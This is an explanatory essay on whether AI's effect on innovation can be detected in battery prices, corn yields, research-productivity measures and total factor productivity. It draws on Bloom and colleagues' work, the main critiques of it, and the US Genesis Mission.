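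The research company BloombergNEF, which surveys battery prices every December, put the average price of a lithium-ion pack at $108 per kilowatt-hour in 2025, 8% less than a year earlier. The price rose by 7% in 2022, when raw materials became more expensive, then fell by 14% in 2023 and 20% in 2024. If those four changes are a fair guide to the usual yearly variation, the 2026 price would have to fall by about 42%, to $63, to stand out from it.

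BloombergNEF linked the 2025 decline in battery prices to excess factory capacity, competition and a shift to lithium iron phosphate batteries, which are cheaper than nickel-based ones but store less energy per kilogram. Price data would therefore show progress even if average energy density fell.

Crop yields have no price to distort them, but they depend on the weather. According to the US Department of Agriculture, American farmers harvested a record 186.5 bushels of corn per acre in 2025. A line fitted to the previous ten years rises by about 0.6 bushels a year and predicts 177.7 for 2025, with a typical scatter of 3.6. The detection rule gives a margin of

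2.31 × 3.63 × 1.21 ≈ 10.1

so the threshold was 187.8 bushels, and the record harvest fell just short of it. Even a slightly higher yield would have been poor evidence about today's AI models, since breeders need years to develop and test a new variety.

A gradual improvement in corn yield would be even harder to detect. The ten-year record is so noisy that the true trend could be anything from a loss of 0.3 bushels an acre per year to a gain of 1.6. If AI doubled the yearly gain from 0.6 to 1.3, the yield would always stay within the range that this baseline allows. A longer baseline would narrow the range, but it would also include droughts like the one in 2012, which cut the yield to 123 bushels an acre.

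### Research productivity

Cost and performance data leave out how much work went into each improvement. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, put the two together:

research productivity = yearly growth rate of a technology ÷ effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is total research spending divided by the typical wage of a highly educated worker. In an example from Clancy's *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an industry that spent $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earned $20,000, had 1,000 effective researchers. If it spent $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earned $80,000, it still had 1,000. This is not a headcount, because the spending includes equipment and materials.

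Bloom and colleagues' main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They treat this growth rate, roughly 35% a year, as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers working on chips grew 18-fold, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level, a decline of 6.8% a year.

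The decline is 8-fold with a narrower definition of chip research and 26-fold with a broader one. It is 347-fold for Intel alone, but Intel was a tiny company in 1971, so its spending is a poor measure of the whole industry's effort.

Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had declined in almost every area they studied. Between 1969 and 2009, research on corn seed grew 23-fold, while the growth of corn yields slowed. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. Cotton is one of the few exceptions. Its research productivity rose slightly when work on pests and weeds is counted as well as work on seeds.

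### Same growth with fewer researchers

If AI made researchers more productive, companies could use the gain to improve their products faster or to spend less on research. The last two rows of the table show what would happen to chips if AI doubled research productivity from its 2014 level.

| Case | Research effort (1971 = 1) | Growth per unit of effort | Growth in transistors per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
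| 1971 | 1 | 35% | 35% a year |
| 2014 | 18 | 1.9% | 35% a year |
| AI doubles productivity, same effort | 18 | 3.9% | 70% a year |
| AI doubles productivity, half the effort | 9 | 3.9% | 35% a year |

In the last case, the number of transistors per chip would follow its old trend exactly, and nobody could detect AI's contribution from that series alone. This is plausible because chip companies treat Moore's law as a target. A company that can hit the target with half the staff may prefer the savings to a faster pace that its customers and suppliers haven't planned for.

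AI could also have a large effect without anyone cutting research. Chip companies have had to increase their research effort by almost 7% a year to keep chips improving at a steady rate. If AI only stopped research productivity from falling, they could maintain that rate with constant effort, which after ten years would be about half of what the old trend required. Neither the rate of improvement nor the spending would look unusual.

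In principle, the denominator of research productivity accounts for the cost of AI. If a company dismisses researchers and spends their salaries on computing, its total research spending stays the same, and so does its effective number of researchers. Research productivity then rises only if the computing produces more than the researchers did.

Research productivity can rise without AI, so a rise alone wouldn't prove AI's influence. Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity for new drugs by dividing the number of FDA approvals by the industry's research effort. The ratio fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007. It then more than doubled by 2014, to a fifth of its 1970 level, long before anyone designed drugs with today's AI.

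### Objections to the measure

Critics of Bloom and colleagues have questioned whether steady research should produce steady percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and calls it unsurprising that another doubling takes far more people than the first did. Scott Alexander's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) argues that growth could hardly have kept pace with the number of researchers, since that would mean the American economy was growing by about 50% a year.

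Alexander also reports a reply from Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, who argues that percentages are the natural unit for discoveries about chips. A discovery that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension lets a manufacturer fit 5% more on a chip, whether the chip holds a hundred transistors or a million.

Webb's reply is convincing for transistors but less so for crops. Clancy notes that from 1980 to 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant and corn yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels a year. Percentage growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%, which counts as falling research productivity even though the yearly gain in bushels didn't shrink. But Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell in medicine, where they counted drug approvals and years of life saved from cancer and heart disease rather than percentage growth.

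Whether yield gains are measured in bushels or percent matters less for detecting AI's effect. A steady gain of 1.5 bushels per acre a year is about 0.8% now and will still be about 0.8% in three years, so a sudden change would look much the same in either unit.

Timing is a more serious problem. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the research done in that period, even though research adds to a stock of knowledge that contributes to growth for many years. If a seed company dismissed half its researchers because it expected AI to replace them, varieties it had already bred would keep reaching farmers, so yields would keep rising and measured research productivity would double at once. If the AI turned out to be useless, the damage would appear only when the supply of new varieties ran low.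 A company that invested heavily in AI would look unproductive until the results arrived.

Another objection is that progress often comes from replacing a technology instead of improving it. In Guzey and Rischel's example, which Clancy summarises, people invented cars rather than breeding faster horses. Bloom and colleagues answer with broader measures, such as company sales and national productivity, which new kinds of product should also raise. These measures also show falling research productivity, though many things besides research affect them. The objection still matters for tracking AI. If AI helped to invent a battery that uses no lithium, the price of lithium-ion packs would not reflect it at first.

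Ideas may also be as easy to find as ever but harder to turn into growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) tracked the patents of American companies over 45 years. On average, patents per unit of research input rose. The link between growth in patents and growth in labour productivity stayed fairly steady, but companies with the same growth in patents grew more slowly than they used to. An essay in the magazine Asterisk uses this to argue that Bloom's measure mixes invention with adoption. For example, if farmers don't buy a better seed, yields stagnate and the breeders look unproductive.

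Patents per researcher can rise for reasons unrelated to invention, so Fort and colleagues' evidence doesn't settle whether ideas are harder to find. But according to Asterisk, they got similar results for "breakthrough" patents, which are worded unlike earlier patents but like later ones. If Fort and colleagues are right, AI could greatly increase the number of useful inventions without much change in the cost or performance of products.

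### The whole economy

Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. Economists often use its growth to measure technological progress because it covers every industry, including new ones. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics usually publishes each year's figure the following spring, then revises it as better output data arrive. Total factor productivity also responds to changes that have little to do with technology. Clancy cites Vollrath's finding that part of the slowdown since 2000 came from consumers spending more on services and workers moving less often.

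Economists disagree about whether AI will affect research enough to show up in these statistics. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year, which is far too small to detect. His estimate leaves out AI's effect on science because he thinks AI is unlikely to produce large scientific advances within the decade.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in the chapter *AI in Science*, argue that AI is already changing how researchers produce knowledge. They represent research productivity as the product of four terms, one each for finding questions, generating ideas, designing tests and carrying them out. Doubling any one term doubles productivity, unless a bottleneck at another stage cancels the gain. They would consider a rise in long-run growth from 2% to 4% a year transformational, and they expect human judgement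 to remain essential.

Bloom and his co-authors were more sceptical when they explained their findings on VoxEU. They compared research to drilling for oil in increasingly difficult rock. They accepted that research might soon get easier, as AI enthusiasts hope, but considered history a safer guide.

The US government aims to double research productivity in a decade through the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in November 2025 to coordinate research between federal agencies, and two dozen AI companies have joined, according to Axios' *2025's AI-fueled scientific breakthroughs* (2025). There seems to be no official formula or starting value for judging whether the mission has met its goal.

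Under Bloom and colleagues' definition, the target would be extremely ambitious. If research productivity kept falling by about 5% a year, it would be 40% lower after ten years, so doubling today's level would put it at more than three times the trend. Total factor productivity has grown by about 1.5% a year on average. It would grow by 3% a year if research productivity doubled and research effort stayed constant, and by more than 4% if effort kept rising at its historical rate.

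A definition based on papers or patents per dollar would be much easier to meet and would give an answer sooner. Under the economic definition, if a mission met its target in 2035, the first figures would not come out until 2036, and it would take several more years to tell a lasting rise from a single good year.
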